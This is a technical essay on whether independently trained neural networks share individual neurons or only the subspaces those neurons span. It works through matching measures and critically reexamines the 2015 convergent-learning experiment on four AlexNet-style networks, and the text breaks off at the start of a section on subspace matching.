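# Do independently trained neural networks share individual neurons or only the subspaces their neurons span?

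## Units, axes and spans: what it means for two networks to agree

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers made of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, a few examples at a time, until the network does its task well. Two runs on the same data therefore start and finish with different weights, but they tend to reach about the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random weights, and the classifiers' accuracies fell within a fifth of a percentage point of one another.

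Equal accuracy does not establish what two networks have learned. Both might contain a neuron that responds to curves and another that responds to dog snouts. Or both might hold the same information, mixed so differently across their neurons that no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Much research on the inner workings of networks examines single neurons, and its findings about one network apply to another only if the second has matching neurons. The problem is more serious if a network's individual neurons are arbitrary even within that network. As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studying single neurons would then reveal nothing that studying random mixtures of neurons would not.

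A run's seed is its random initial weights and the random order of its training data. "Two seeds" means two independently trained networks.

### A layer as a table of responses

Researchers record a layer's responses to a fixed list of inputs in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. In an ordinary layer, a unit is one neuron. In a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across every position of an image, a unit is one channel, meaning all the responses of one filter. A channel produces many numbers per image (55 × 55 = 3,025 in the first layer of the 2015 networks), so researchers must choose how to fit them into one column. Li and colleagues give every position in every image its own row. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) keeps only the value at the centre of each channel, which leaves one row per image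 and greatly reduces the later computation.

A column of this table is the unit's activation vector. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, define it for a unit i and inputs x₁, …, xₘ as

zᵢ = (zᵢ(x₁), zᵢ(x₂), …, zᵢ(xₘ)).

Each row holds the whole layer's response to a single input, while each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Rows are points in a space with one axis per unit, so "unit" and "axis" mean the same thing in that space. Columns are arrows in a space with one dimension per input. Both pictures depend on the choice of inputs, since two units with identical columns for a set of photographs may still respond differently to line drawings.

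The span of a group of units is the set of all weighted sums of their activation vectors. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) explains why spans matter. A unit in the next layer computes something like ReLU(Σ wᵢzᵢ + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the previous layer affects it only through a weighted sum. If two groups of units have the same span, then for any weights on one group, some weights on the other give the same sum for every input, so the next layer can receive the same information from either.

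A basis of a span is a set of vectors from which every member of the span can be built as a weighted sum in exactly one way. The units' columns form a basis if none of them is a weighted sum of the rest, but a span of two or more dimensions has infinitely many other bases. Two networks share neurons if the same columns appear in both tables, and share only a subspace if the columns differ but have the same span.

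### Why the order of units carries no information

Unit 17 of one network has no special relation to unit 17 of another. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is the nonlinear function, acting on each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list of numbers and does nothing else. Because φ treats every unit alike, reordering before φ has the same effect as reordering after it: φ(Pz) = Pφ(z). So one can shuffle the rows of W₁ and the entries of b₁, shuffle the columns of W₂ to match, and obtain different weight matrices that compute the same function on every input. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) applies exactly this operation to bring several seeds into a common order, and leaves the output biases b₂ as they are because hidden units do not index them.

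The first layer of the 2015 networks has 96 units, which can be ordered in 96! (about 10¹⁵⁰) ways without changing the function the network computes. Random initialisation makes no ordering more likely than another, so any comparison of neurons between seeds must begin by searching for counterparts. The scale of a unit's response is nearly as arbitrary. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing downstream. Li and colleagues therefore compare units by correlation, which does not depend on scale.

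### Three kinds of map between layers

Let X and Y be the response tables of corresponding layers in two networks, with the same inputs in the same rows and each column shifted to have mean zero. To compare them, we choose a class of matrices, find the matrix M in that class that minimizes the squared error between XM and Y, and report the average correlation between the columns of XM and the matching columns of Y. The result depends on which class of matrices we allow.

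The strictest choice restricts M to permutations, which reorder the units of X without mixing them, so each unit of one network is paired with a different unit of the other. This gives the permutation score. A high score means that the two networks share their units' tuning, the profile of responses that each unit gives across the inputs. Efficient algorithms for assignment problems find the best pairing without trying every ordering, which would be infeasible.

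Semi-matching relaxes one-to-one matching by letting each unit take its most correlated counterpart, even if another unit has already taken it. This is simple, but it favors large layers. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains the units of both. Semi-matching from either small network to the large one gives a perfect score of 1, although the small networks score 0 against each other. The paper proposes soft matching instead, which splits a unit's weight among several counterparts when the layers differ in size and gives every unit within a layer the same total weight. Soft matching scores each small network 0.5 against the large one, and it reduces to one-to-one matching when the layers are the same size.

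A looser comparison allows M to be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. M can then mix units as long as it preserves every distance and angle between inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) restricts its maps to this class because a general linear map can absorb differences of scale and reshape the pattern of covariance. The best fit under this restriction gives the Procrustes score. A high score means that the layers share a geometry, so inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. The units may still be tuned differently, because many different sets of tuning profiles produce the same geometry.

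The loosest of the three puts no restriction on M, which may stretch some directions, shrink others and drop some altogether. A high linear score means that weighted sums of X's units can reproduce Y's units, or equivalently that Y's columns lie in the span of X's. This can hold in only one direction, as when X contains everything in Y and more, so Kapoor and colleagues average the X-to-Y and Y-to-X scores.

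Every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is linear, so moving from permutations to orthogonal maps to linear maps never increases the error on the data used for fitting. Part of the improvement may be spurious, because a linear map between two layers of 512 units has 262,144 adjustable numbers and can fit accidents of the sample. Kapoor and colleagues guard against this by fitting on four fifths of the inputs and scoring on the remaining fifth, in rotation, as do Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. Even then, a high linear score is fairly weak evidence of similarity. Across 35 vision models, Wu and colleagues found that linear prediction distinguished families of models less well than measures sensitive to geometry or tuning.

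### A worked example with two units

Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units, a and b, each with variance 1. Network B also has two units, p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2. Four inputs are enough to show how the two networks' units compare.

| Input | a | b | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

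A's units are linear combinations of B's, with a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (p − q)/√2, so the spans are identical and the linear score is 1. Distances between inputs are also the same in both networks. Inputs 1 and 2 are a distance of 2 apart, and inputs 1 and 4 are 2.83 apart. B is A rotated by 45 degrees, with the order of its units swapped, so the Procrustes score is also 1.

One-to-one matching gives a different answer. Pairing a with p and b with q gives correlations of 0.71 and −0.71, which average to zero. The best pairing, a with q and b with p, gives 0.71 for both. Semi-matching does not help, because no unit in B correlates with any unit in A above 0.71. No unit in B has the same tuning as a, which separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. Unit p, for example, responds to inputs 1 and 4 in opposite directions and gives zero for the other two.

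The figure of 0.71 applies only to mixtures of two units. If each unit of B mixed a hundred units of A equally, every correlation between the networks would be 0.1 in size. A random rotation mixes units unevenly, so a unit's best match correlates somewhat more strongly than that by chance, by an amount that depends on the layer's width. A permutation score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score that arbitrary axes would get.

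Another network, C, has units a and p. It has the same span as A, because b = √2·p − a, but its geometry is distorted. Inputs 1 and 4 are 3.46 apart in C and inputs 2 and 3 are only 2 apart, while both pairs are 2.83 apart in A.

| Compared with A (units a, b) | Permutation score | Procrustes score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with its units reordered (b, a) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (p, q) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
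| C (a, p) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

C scores higher than B on matching but lower on geometry, so the three scores do not all measure a single quantity called similarity.

### Privileged bases and convergent bases

All of this is about comparing two networks. Whether the axes matter within a single network is a separate question, though researchers often conflate the two.

A basis is privileged if an arbitrary rotation of its axes would not serve the network equally well. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of a network with no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x, whose hidden layer has a non-privileged basis. The hidden layer can be rotated by any orthogonal matrix O and the next layer can undo the rotation, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. The function therefore doesn't determine what a single hidden unit represents. Word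 embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language models, also have a non-privileged basis, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

A nonlinearity that acts unit by unit breaks the symmetry, because rotating before it no longer gives the same result as rotating after it. After a ReLU is applied to the four inputs in the table above, A still returns four different rows, but B returns (0, 0) for both input 3 and input 4. The units' axes are the usual privileged basis only because the usual nonlinearities act along them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaces these nonlinearities with functions that favour other directions, and after training the activations cluster around those directions instead. A privileged basis also doesn't guarantee that each unit carries one recognisable feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues show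 that small networks can store more features than they have units by using overlapping directions, which they call superposition.

Axes can also stand out when the network doesn't depend on them. The residual stream of a transformer, the design behind current language models, is a running sum that every block reads from and adds to through linear maps. No unit-by-unit nonlinearity is applied to it, so in theory its axes are arbitrary. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found extreme values concentrated in particular coordinates, 20 to 60 out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match barely changed the loss, and models trained with random rotations built in did as well as the ordinary one. They think the most likely cause is Adam, a common training algorithm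 that scales its updates separately for each weight. They call such a basis privileged because its coordinates stand out statistically, which is a weaker condition than the network depending on them.

A basis is convergent if independently trained networks arrive at the same one, apart from the order of the units. Khosla and Williams contrast the "convergent basis hypothesis", that networks share such a basis, with an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that they reach similar subspaces with randomly rotated axes. The terminology is not settled. De Varda and colleagues call an axis privileged if it recurs across systems, and note another sense of the word, in which the axis aligns with an interpretable feature.

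Two networks can each have a privileged basis without having the same one. For example, one network can compute |x| exactly for x between −1 and 1 as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and another can compute it as 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1. If the two sums that enter the ReLUs in either network are rotated by 45 degrees, no choice of output weights can recover |x|. Each network therefore depends on its own axes. The networks share only the unit ReLU(x), even though each network's units are weighted sums of the other's plus a constant. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that a shared span does force shared axes for sufficiently hard tasks and sufficiently small networks, but this does not follow from the definitions alone.

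Inferring from matching neurons that some axes are special is safer than inferring from special axes that neurons will match. If neither the architecture nor the training procedure singled out particular axes, every rotated version of a solution would be as likely as the original, and networks trained from two seeds would match no better than they would under a random rotation. Agreement above that level shows that something singles out particular axes, though the cause may be the training algorithm rather than what the network computes.

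Convergence also comes in degrees, and much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from using different standards of comparison. Brown and colleagues test whether image classifiers trained from two different seeds have the same units up to reordering. They find correlations well below 1 and conclude that the basis matters but is not unique. Khosla and Williams test whether the units of two such networks match better than randomly rotated ones, find that they do, and conclude that the networks converge. Both results can hold for the same pair of networks, since units can match better than rotated ones and still match imperfectly.

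## Matching neurons across four AlexNet-style networks: the 2015 experiment

In their 2015 experiment, Li and colleagues first tested whether units pair up one to one, then used looser comparisons when many of them did not. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) credits the experiment as the first work, as far as its authors know, to ask directly whether independently trained networks learn the same representations. Li and colleagues published the full version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2016, and state in the abstract that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the specific basis vectors that span them. Their evidence for this is reasonable for the first layer, thinner for the second and almost absent for the next three.

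### Four networks of one design

The networks follow AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012. It has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers. The original design ran on two graphics processors, and in some layers each channel received input from only half of the channels before it. Li and colleagues removed this split because it would have imposed groups on the units, and they wanted to study only the groups that training produces. They also moved a normalisation step after pooling, following the defaults of Caffe, the software library they used.

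The four networks, Net1 to Net4, were trained on the ImageNet 2012 photographs from different random initialisations. Their top-ranked label was correct for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images, compared with 59.3% for the original AlexNet. Because the four performed about equally well, differences between their units cannot be due to a failed training run.

Next they ran the networks over the whole validation set and computed the correlation between every unit of one network and every unit in the same layer of another. For unit i of one network, with responses X, and unit j of the other, with responses Y, this is

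cᵢⱼ = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Yⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ),

where μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. In a convolutional layer the average runs over every position of every image, from 3,025 positions per image in conv1 down to 169 in conv3, conv4 and conv5. The result for conv1 is a table of 96 × 96 correlations. They compared units only within the same layer, so a feature that appears in conv3 of one network and conv4 of the other would count as missing from both.

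The measure had to be independent of scale because similar units in different networks can have very different average activations. Within a layer, the most active units average ten to a hundred times the output of the least active. The averages, sorted from highest to lowest, form much the same curve in all four networks, but similar units fall at different places on it. One conv2 unit in Net1 responds to horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in Net2 and Net4 average about 27, so a measure sensitive to scale would have treated them as quite different. Net3 has no such unit among its eight most active. In conv1, the two most active units of Net1 respond to plain patches of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active units in Net2 or Net3 does.

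These averages are the only comparison that uses all four networks. For the pairings, maps and clusterings, Li and colleagues compared Net1 with Net2, one of six possible pairs. They do not report how much the results vary across pairs, so it is hard to tell how much the percentages below would change with two other seeds.

### Pairing units one to one

Li and colleagues matched the units of Net1 and Net2 in two ways. Semi-matching lets several units share a partner, while one-to-one matching gives each unit a different partner and maximises the total correlation.

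An invented example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are units of Net1, v₁ and v₂ are units of Net2, and their correlations are as follows.

| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| u₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Semi-matching pairs both u₁ and u₂ with v₁, for an average correlation of 0.85. One-to-one matching can either pair u₁ with v₁ and u₂ with v₂, for a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, or pair u₁ with v₂ and u₂ with v₁, for a total of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. The second total is higher, so u₁ is paired with v₂ even though it correlates more strongly with v₁. A low correlation in a one-to-one matching may therefore only mean that a unit's best match was paired with another unit. Semi-matching never gives a lower total than one-to-one matching because it has fewer constraints.

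*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter filter, keeping a pair only if each unit is the other's nearest neighbour. In the example, this keeps u₁ with v₁ and drops u₂ and v₂. The filter is useful for finding reliable counterparts but less useful for describing a whole layer, because it drops the units that are in dispute.

The two matching procedures agreed for most conv1 units, particularly where the correlations were high. For the best pairs, the image patches that activated each unit most strongly also looked nearly identical. For the worst-matched conv1 units, correlations under semi-matching fell to about 0.3, even though each unit could be matched with any of the 96 units in Net2. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, but that some rarer features in one network have no single-unit counterpart in the other.

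They then counted the Net1 units that have no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5. The last column gives unit counts calculated from their percentages and the layer sizes.

| Layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 | Approximate number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

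Over the five layers, about 900 of 1,376 units, roughly two thirds, have no match above the threshold. Based on average correlations, Li and colleagues describe the matches as best in conv1 and conv5 and worse in between, but by these counts conv5 does worse than conv2 and conv3. They do not specify which pairing procedure produced the counts. If it was one-to-one matching, some unmatched units may have a good partner that was paired with another unit.

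### Checking the matches with mutual information

Correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two units. Two units could depend on each other in some other way and still have a low correlation. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's response reduces uncertainty about the other's:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

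where the sum runs over pairs of values a and b. If the units are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b) everywhere and the sum is zero.

To estimate these probabilities, they drew 60,000 random activations and sorted each unit's values into bins that each held 5% of its responses. They added a separate bin for values at or near zero, because a ReLU unit outputs zero for much of its input. They found that seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same and judged the other results qualitatively unchanged.

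This is good evidence that the strongest matches do not depend on the choice of measure, but weaker evidence about the unmatched units, where a curved relationship would make a difference. The paper does not report how many units in conv3 to conv5 lack a partner under mutual information.

### What a correlation of 0.5 means

The cutoff of 0.5 is lenient for showing that two networks contain the same neuron. A unit that correlates at 0.5 with another accounts for a quarter (0.5²) of its variance. An even mixture of k uncorrelated units correlates with each of them at 1/√k, which is 0.58 for three units and 0.5 for four, so a mixture of three counts as a match. The 83% of conv1 units above the cutoff must include some close copies, because the top-ranked pairs are nearly identical, but the figure does not distinguish copies from small mixtures.

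The cutoff also has no chance baseline. Randomly rotating one network's axes should destroy any correspondence between individual units, yet Kapoor and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers rotated this way still reached average matched correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 in their best layer. Brown and colleagues found that at most network widths, two untrained networks match each other better than two trained ones. Without a comparable figure for the 2015 networks, we can't tell how many of the 83% would have passed the cutoff even if individual units did not correspond.

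A correlation below 0.5 also doesn't establish that a feature is missing from the other network. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compared small networks that had learned some of the same features but arranged them differently across their units, and almost all the units had a best correlation under 0.5. The 92% figure for conv4 shows that individual units there rarely correspond, but not whether Net1 and Net2 detect different features at that depth or the same features arranged differently across units.

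### Six face filters against five

One-to-one matching often gave a much lower correlation than semi-matching for the same unit. Li and colleagues hypothesize that the networks may use different numbers of units to span the same subspace. In their hypothetical example, Net1 spans a subspace of human faces with six units and Net2 spans it with five. One-to-one matching can pair five of Net1's units with their nearest counterparts, but the sixth is matched with an almost unrelated unit, even though Net2 represents faces just as fully.

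The case explains why a unit might have a good semi-match but a bad one-to-one match. Semi-matching would have let the sixth face unit share a partner, so the case does not explain the conv1 units whose best correlation with any unit in Net2 is about 0.3. Net2 either lacks those units' features or spreads each one over several units.

The case also uses "span" loosely. Six units can span the same subspace as five only if at least one of the six is a weighted sum of the others. Units that pass through a ReLU are rarely exact weighted sums of other units, so in practice the claim has to be that the sixth unit adds little to the span. Pairing units cannot measure how much it adds.

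### Predicting a unit from a few others

To look beyond pairs, Li and colleagues trained a "mapping layer" that predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other. In a convolutional layer the same weights apply at every position. With x for the responses of the source layer and y for those of the target, training looks for the weights W that minimise

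Σ ‖y − Wx‖² + λ Σ |Wᵢⱼ|.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which makes the model a LASSO. It penalizes the total size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. With λ = 0 the map is dense, meaning every source unit may contribute to every prediction. As λ grows, each prediction relies on fewer source units. A one-to-one matching is the extreme case where every row and column of W contains a single nonzero weight.

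Both x and y are responses after the ReLU. Li and colleagues first rescaled every channel to have mean zero and the same small variance. Without this step, the map would mainly fit the most active channels, because they would dominate the error. The rescaling also makes errors roughly comparable between layers. Li and colleagues report the following average prediction errors after 4,500 training steps.

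| Penalty λ | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dense) | 0.170 | 0.372 | 0.434 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.169 | 0.368 | 0.427 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.162 | 0.337 | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.172 | 0.392 | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.436 |
| 10⁻² | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 0.478 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.477 |

In conv1, a penalty of 10⁻³ sets most of the weights to zero but barely raises the error, from 0.170 for the dense map to 0.172. Li and colleagues infer that a few units of one network are enough to predict a unit of the other. For closer study they chose a somewhat stronger penalty, 10⁻²·⁶, which left an average of 4.7 source units per target but raised the error to 0.235, about 38% above the dense map's. For conv2 they used 10⁻³, which left an average of 2.5 source units per target and an error of 0.392, about 5%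 above the dense map's.

The averages of 2.5 for conv2 and 4.7 for conv1 aren't directly comparable, because the layers differ in both penalty and prediction quality. A target that no source unit predicts well tends to receive few weights or none, which lowers the average. The lower conv2 figure therefore doesn't show that conv2 units correspond more simply than conv1 units.

Li and colleagues do not state the scale of the prediction error, which is needed to judge how good the predictions are in absolute terms, but it can plausibly be inferred. Caffe's standard squared-error loss takes half the squared difference, averaged over examples, according to the library's *Sum-of-Squares / Euclidean Loss Layer* documentation. The rescaling gives each image's responses a total squared length of about 1, so if the experiment used that loss, a map that always predicts the mean would score about 0.5.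 The heavily penalised maps, which have almost no weights left to predict with, all score between 0.477 and 0.518. These scores are consistent with the experiment having used the standard loss.

On that scale, the dense conv1 map accounts for about 66% of the variance in Net2's units, and the 4.7-unit version for about 53%. The dense conv2 map accounts for about 26%, and the 2.5-unit version for about 22%. The conv1 result is fairly strong because half the variance of a typical unit can be recovered from about five of the other network's 96 units. The conv2 result is much weaker because, although sparse maps do nearly as well as dense ones, neither kind captures most of the variance.

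### The failed maps for conv3 to conv5

In the three later layers, even the dense maps predict badly. In conv4, the dense map scores 0.478 and the most heavily penalised map 0.488, so allowing all 384 source units to contribute barely helps. In conv5, the dense map does slightly worse than the most heavily penalised one, scoring 0.484 against 0.477. Li and colleagues report no further mapping results for these layers. They write that they do not fully understand why the maps perform poorly, but that the representations could be unique to each network or the optimisation could have settled on poor weights.

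The table suggests that the optimisation is at least part of the cause. A dense map can use any weights, including those of a penalised map, so once training has converged, its error on the data used for fitting cannot be higher than the penalised map's. Yet in all five layers a mild penalty lowers the error, in conv4 from 0.478 to 0.423. Overfitting could produce this pattern on new data, but it is unlikely here because each conv4 prediction has 384 weights to fit and every image supplies 169 positions to fit them on. More likely, 4,500 steps were too few. A mild penalty can help an unfinished fit by shrinking weights that training has not yet corrected, including what remains of their random starting values.

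The matching results offer a separate check on conv5. A quarter of its units have a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, which accounts for at least a quarter of each such unit's variance. A linear map using only those pairs would account for at least 6% of the layer's variance and have an error of about 0.47 or lower. The trained dense map had an error of 0.484. If the error scale above is right and the match counts are similar in both directions, better linear weights existed that training had not reached.

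Another cause may be the choice to compare responses after the ReLU. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet variants from different seeds and fitted linear maps between corresponding layers. The maps worked only moderately well in the middle layers when they used responses after the activation function, but corresponding layers were close to linearly related at every depth before it.

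A two-unit case shows how this can happen. Suppose that, before the ReLU, one network computes x₁ and x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂, which is a linear function of them. After the ReLU, the first network outputs (0, 0) whenever x₁ and x₂ are both negative. The second network's output still varies across those inputs, because x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative, so no linear map from the first network's outputs can reproduce it.

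Thobani and colleagues then built a map that undoes the source network's activation function, applies a linear map and reapplies the activation function. It predicted responses substantially better than linear regression. A far more flexible seven-layer network, trained on a million response patterns, did only slightly better, which suggests that the simple map had captured most of what the networks share. Unlike the 2015 networks, theirs were trained with a contrastive method on 64 × 64 images and used a smooth activation function with added noise. That function is invertible, whereas a ReLU discards its negative inputs. Their result therefore makes it plausible that the later layers of Li and colleagues' networks were more alike than the 2015 maps suggest, but doesn't prove it.

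### Clustering units from both networks

Li and colleagues also looked for the shared subspaces themselves, by sorting units of both networks into common groups. One method starts from the sparse conv1 map. It places the 96 units of Net1 and the 96 units of Net2 in a single table,

B = [ I  W ; Wᵀ  I ],

where I is the identity matrix and W holds the learned weights. The procedure, hierarchical agglomerative clustering, finds the largest weight off the diagonal and joins the two units it connects. From then on it treats them as one item, whose weight to any other unit or group is the average over its members. It repeats this until all 192 units form a single tree, which takes 191 steps.

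Most of the earliest joins contain one unit from each network. Larger groups form slightly further up the tree, and Li and colleagues show two that each contain four units from Net1 and four from Net2. They describe each group as a four-dimensional subspace that both networks span. The early joins are informative because the procedure does not force units to pair across networks rather than join a growing group. The claim about shared subspaces is less secure, because the procedure always builds larger groups until everything is joined, and Li and colleagues do not measure how well the four units from one network predict the four from the other.

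The other method, spectral clustering, uses correlations instead of learned weights, so it covers all five layers. It treats each unit in the two networks as a point in a graph and links two units when their correlation exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.2 for the conv2 hierarchy they display. It then uses eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix to place strongly linked units near one another, and an ordinary clustering algorithm divides them into groups. Li and colleagues started with 40 groups in conv1 and 100 in every other layer, then split the largest groups again.

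Some of the groups are easy to recognise. In conv1, groups of units from both networks respond to edges at 45 degrees, edges at 135 degrees, or blobs of colour. In conv2, one group has three units of Net1 and three of Net2 that respond to red and magenta objects, and another has four units of Net1 and three of Net2 that respond to green objects.

The green group is the closest real example in the experiment of the six-and-five face case. It shows that the number of units that respond to similar content can differ between two seeds, and that a one-to-one matching must then leave some unit with a poor partner. It does not show that the seven units share a subspace. Three units span at most three dimensions, so the four units of Net1 fit in the same span only if one of them is close to a weighted sum of the others. Li and colleagues do not test this, and we cannot determine it from the similarity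 of the units' top-scoring image patches.

Grouping units by correlation can detect small groups of similar units, but it cannot rule out that the networks also share large subspaces. An even mixture of 25 uncorrelated units correlates at only 0.2 with each of them. If Net2 contained a rotated version of a 30-unit group in Net1, with the mixing spread evenly, no correlation between the two groups would reach the threshold, and they would look unrelated.

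These results suggest that the networks do not share some groups. After the extra splitting, conv3, conv4 and conv5 had 130, 155 and 131 groups. Li and colleagues plotted the similarity between networks within each group, but cut the curves off after 100 groups because the rest had units from only one network and so had zero similarity. That implies at least 30, 55 and 31 single-network groups, or roughly a quarter to a third of each layer's total. They do not report the sizes of these groups, and many may contain only one or two units.

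### Local, slightly distributed and fully distributed codes

Li and colleagues relate their findings to an old dispute about whether brains and networks store information in local or distributed codes. In a local code, one unit carries a feature, while in a distributed code the feature is a pattern over many units, and a single unit has little meaning by itself. They organised their 2016 conference talk around the same dispute, under the heading "Local or Distributed?", and opened with the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

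Li et al. (2015) sort units by the kind of map needed to predict them. If a unit has a one-to-one match in another network, that suggests a local code, because both networks have learned the same direction as a single unit. If a unit has no such match but a few units in the other network predict it well, that suggests a slightly distributed code. A fully distributed code would require a dense map, because each unit would be only one of many basis vectors for a large subspace. They conclude that conv1 and conv2 use a mix of local and slightly distributed codes. They don't label conv3 to conv5, and their scheme couldn't, because a layer counts as fully distributed only if dense maps succeed where sparse maps fail, and in those layers the dense maps failed too.

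The scheme uses the relation between two networks to classify the code inside each one, and it can be wrong in either direction. Suppose Net1 has one unit for green objects and another for round objects, while Net2 has two units that each mix the two features. Every prediction from one network to the other then needs two source units, so the scheme would classify both codes as slightly distributed, even though Net1's code is local.

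Conversely, a close match does not guarantee that a unit carries a single feature. Other researchers had already found units that respond to both wheels and faces, and Li and colleagues ask whether training consistently produces such units because they are useful or whether they are accidents of particular runs. If networks trained from two seeds produced the same wheel-and-face unit, the two copies would match almost perfectly, but neither would be local in the usual sense of representing one feature. One-to-one matches are evidence that networks converge on the same basis, but other evidence is needed to show that this basis lines up with recognisable features.

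### Shared subspaces, different basis vectors?

The experiment supports the two halves of the abstract's claim unequally. The best evidence for shared subspaces is the conv1 map, which recovers about half the variance of Net2's units from a handful of units in Net1. Equal spans would also require an accurate map from Net2 to Net1, and Li and colleagues report none. Even the dense conv1 map seems to leave about a third of the variance unexplained, so "overlapping" describes the subspaces better than "common". Wang and colleagues, whose co-author John Hopcroft also worked on the 2015 experiment, later replaced these informal groups with an exact definition of when two sets of units match as subspaces.

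The claim that the basis vectors differ is too broad for conv1. Many conv1 units have a close counterpart in the other network, the two pairing procedures mostly agree on which unit it is, and most of the first joins in the clustering link one unit from each network. The two networks approximately share these basis vectors. The claim fits the remaining conv1 units and a larger part of conv2. In conv3 to conv5 the individual units clearly differ, but the experiment provides no working map between the networks to show that they share a subspace. The weak matches in these layers are equally consistent with the networks having learned different features.

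Li and colleagues treat their study as an initial investigation and propose follow-ups. One is to remove the units that have no counterpart and see whether accuracy falls. If it barely changed, the unmatched units would look like accidents of a particular run, and the units that matter would match across networks more often than the percentages suggest. Another is to repeat the comparison on other architectures, since all four networks share one. Kapoor and colleagues have since compared networks trained from different seeds within the VGG and ResNet families of image classifiers. Linear maps between these networks also weaken with depth, but they still align the deeper layers substantially, so the near-total failure of the 2015 maps after conv2 is not a general property of image classifiers.

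## Measuring whether the spans are shared

Li and colleagues suggested that two networks may share subspaces even where their individual units differ, but they had no exact test for this. Wang and colleagues devised one in 2018, and by its standard most convolutional layers of two independently trained networks don't share their spans either. Measures based on correlation can give much higher scores for similar networks. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how strict the measures are, and some may come from recording responses after the nonlinearity instead of before it.

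### An exact definition of a match

Let X be a group of units in one network and Y a group of units in the same layer of another. Write z for a unit's activation vector, |z| for its length, and dist(z, S) for the distance from z to the nearest point of a span S. The two groups form an ε-approximate match if

dist(zₓ, span(Y)) ≤ ε·|zₓ| for every unit x in X, and

dist(zᵧ, span(X)) ≤ ε·|zᵧ| for every unit y in Y.

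For each unit of X, some weighted sum of Y's units must reproduce the unit's activation vector with an error no longer than a fraction ε of that vector's length, and the same must hold with X and Y swapped. The spans must be identical if ε = 0, while ε = 0.5 allows up to a quarter of each activation vector's squared length to remain unexplained.

For a single pair of units with mean zero, the condition means their correlation is at least √(1 − ε²) in absolute value, which is 0.87 when ε = 0.5. Li and colleagues' correlation cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.87, so a match at ε = 0.5 is much stricter.

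The union of two matches is also a match, because adding units to a group never shrinks its span. Any two layers therefore have one largest match that contains all the others. Wang and colleagues call this the maximum match, and their similarity score is the share of all units in the two layers that belong to it.

The score can be the same whether the units match one by one or only as groups. To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that is not a union of smaller matches, and they prove that every match is a union of simple ones. Many simple matches with one unit on each side would mean that the networks share individual neurons. A simple match between two groups of 200 units would mean that the groups share a subspace but no smaller part of one group has a match in the other, as when one group is a rotation of the other that mixes all the units.

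### Finding the maximum match by pruning

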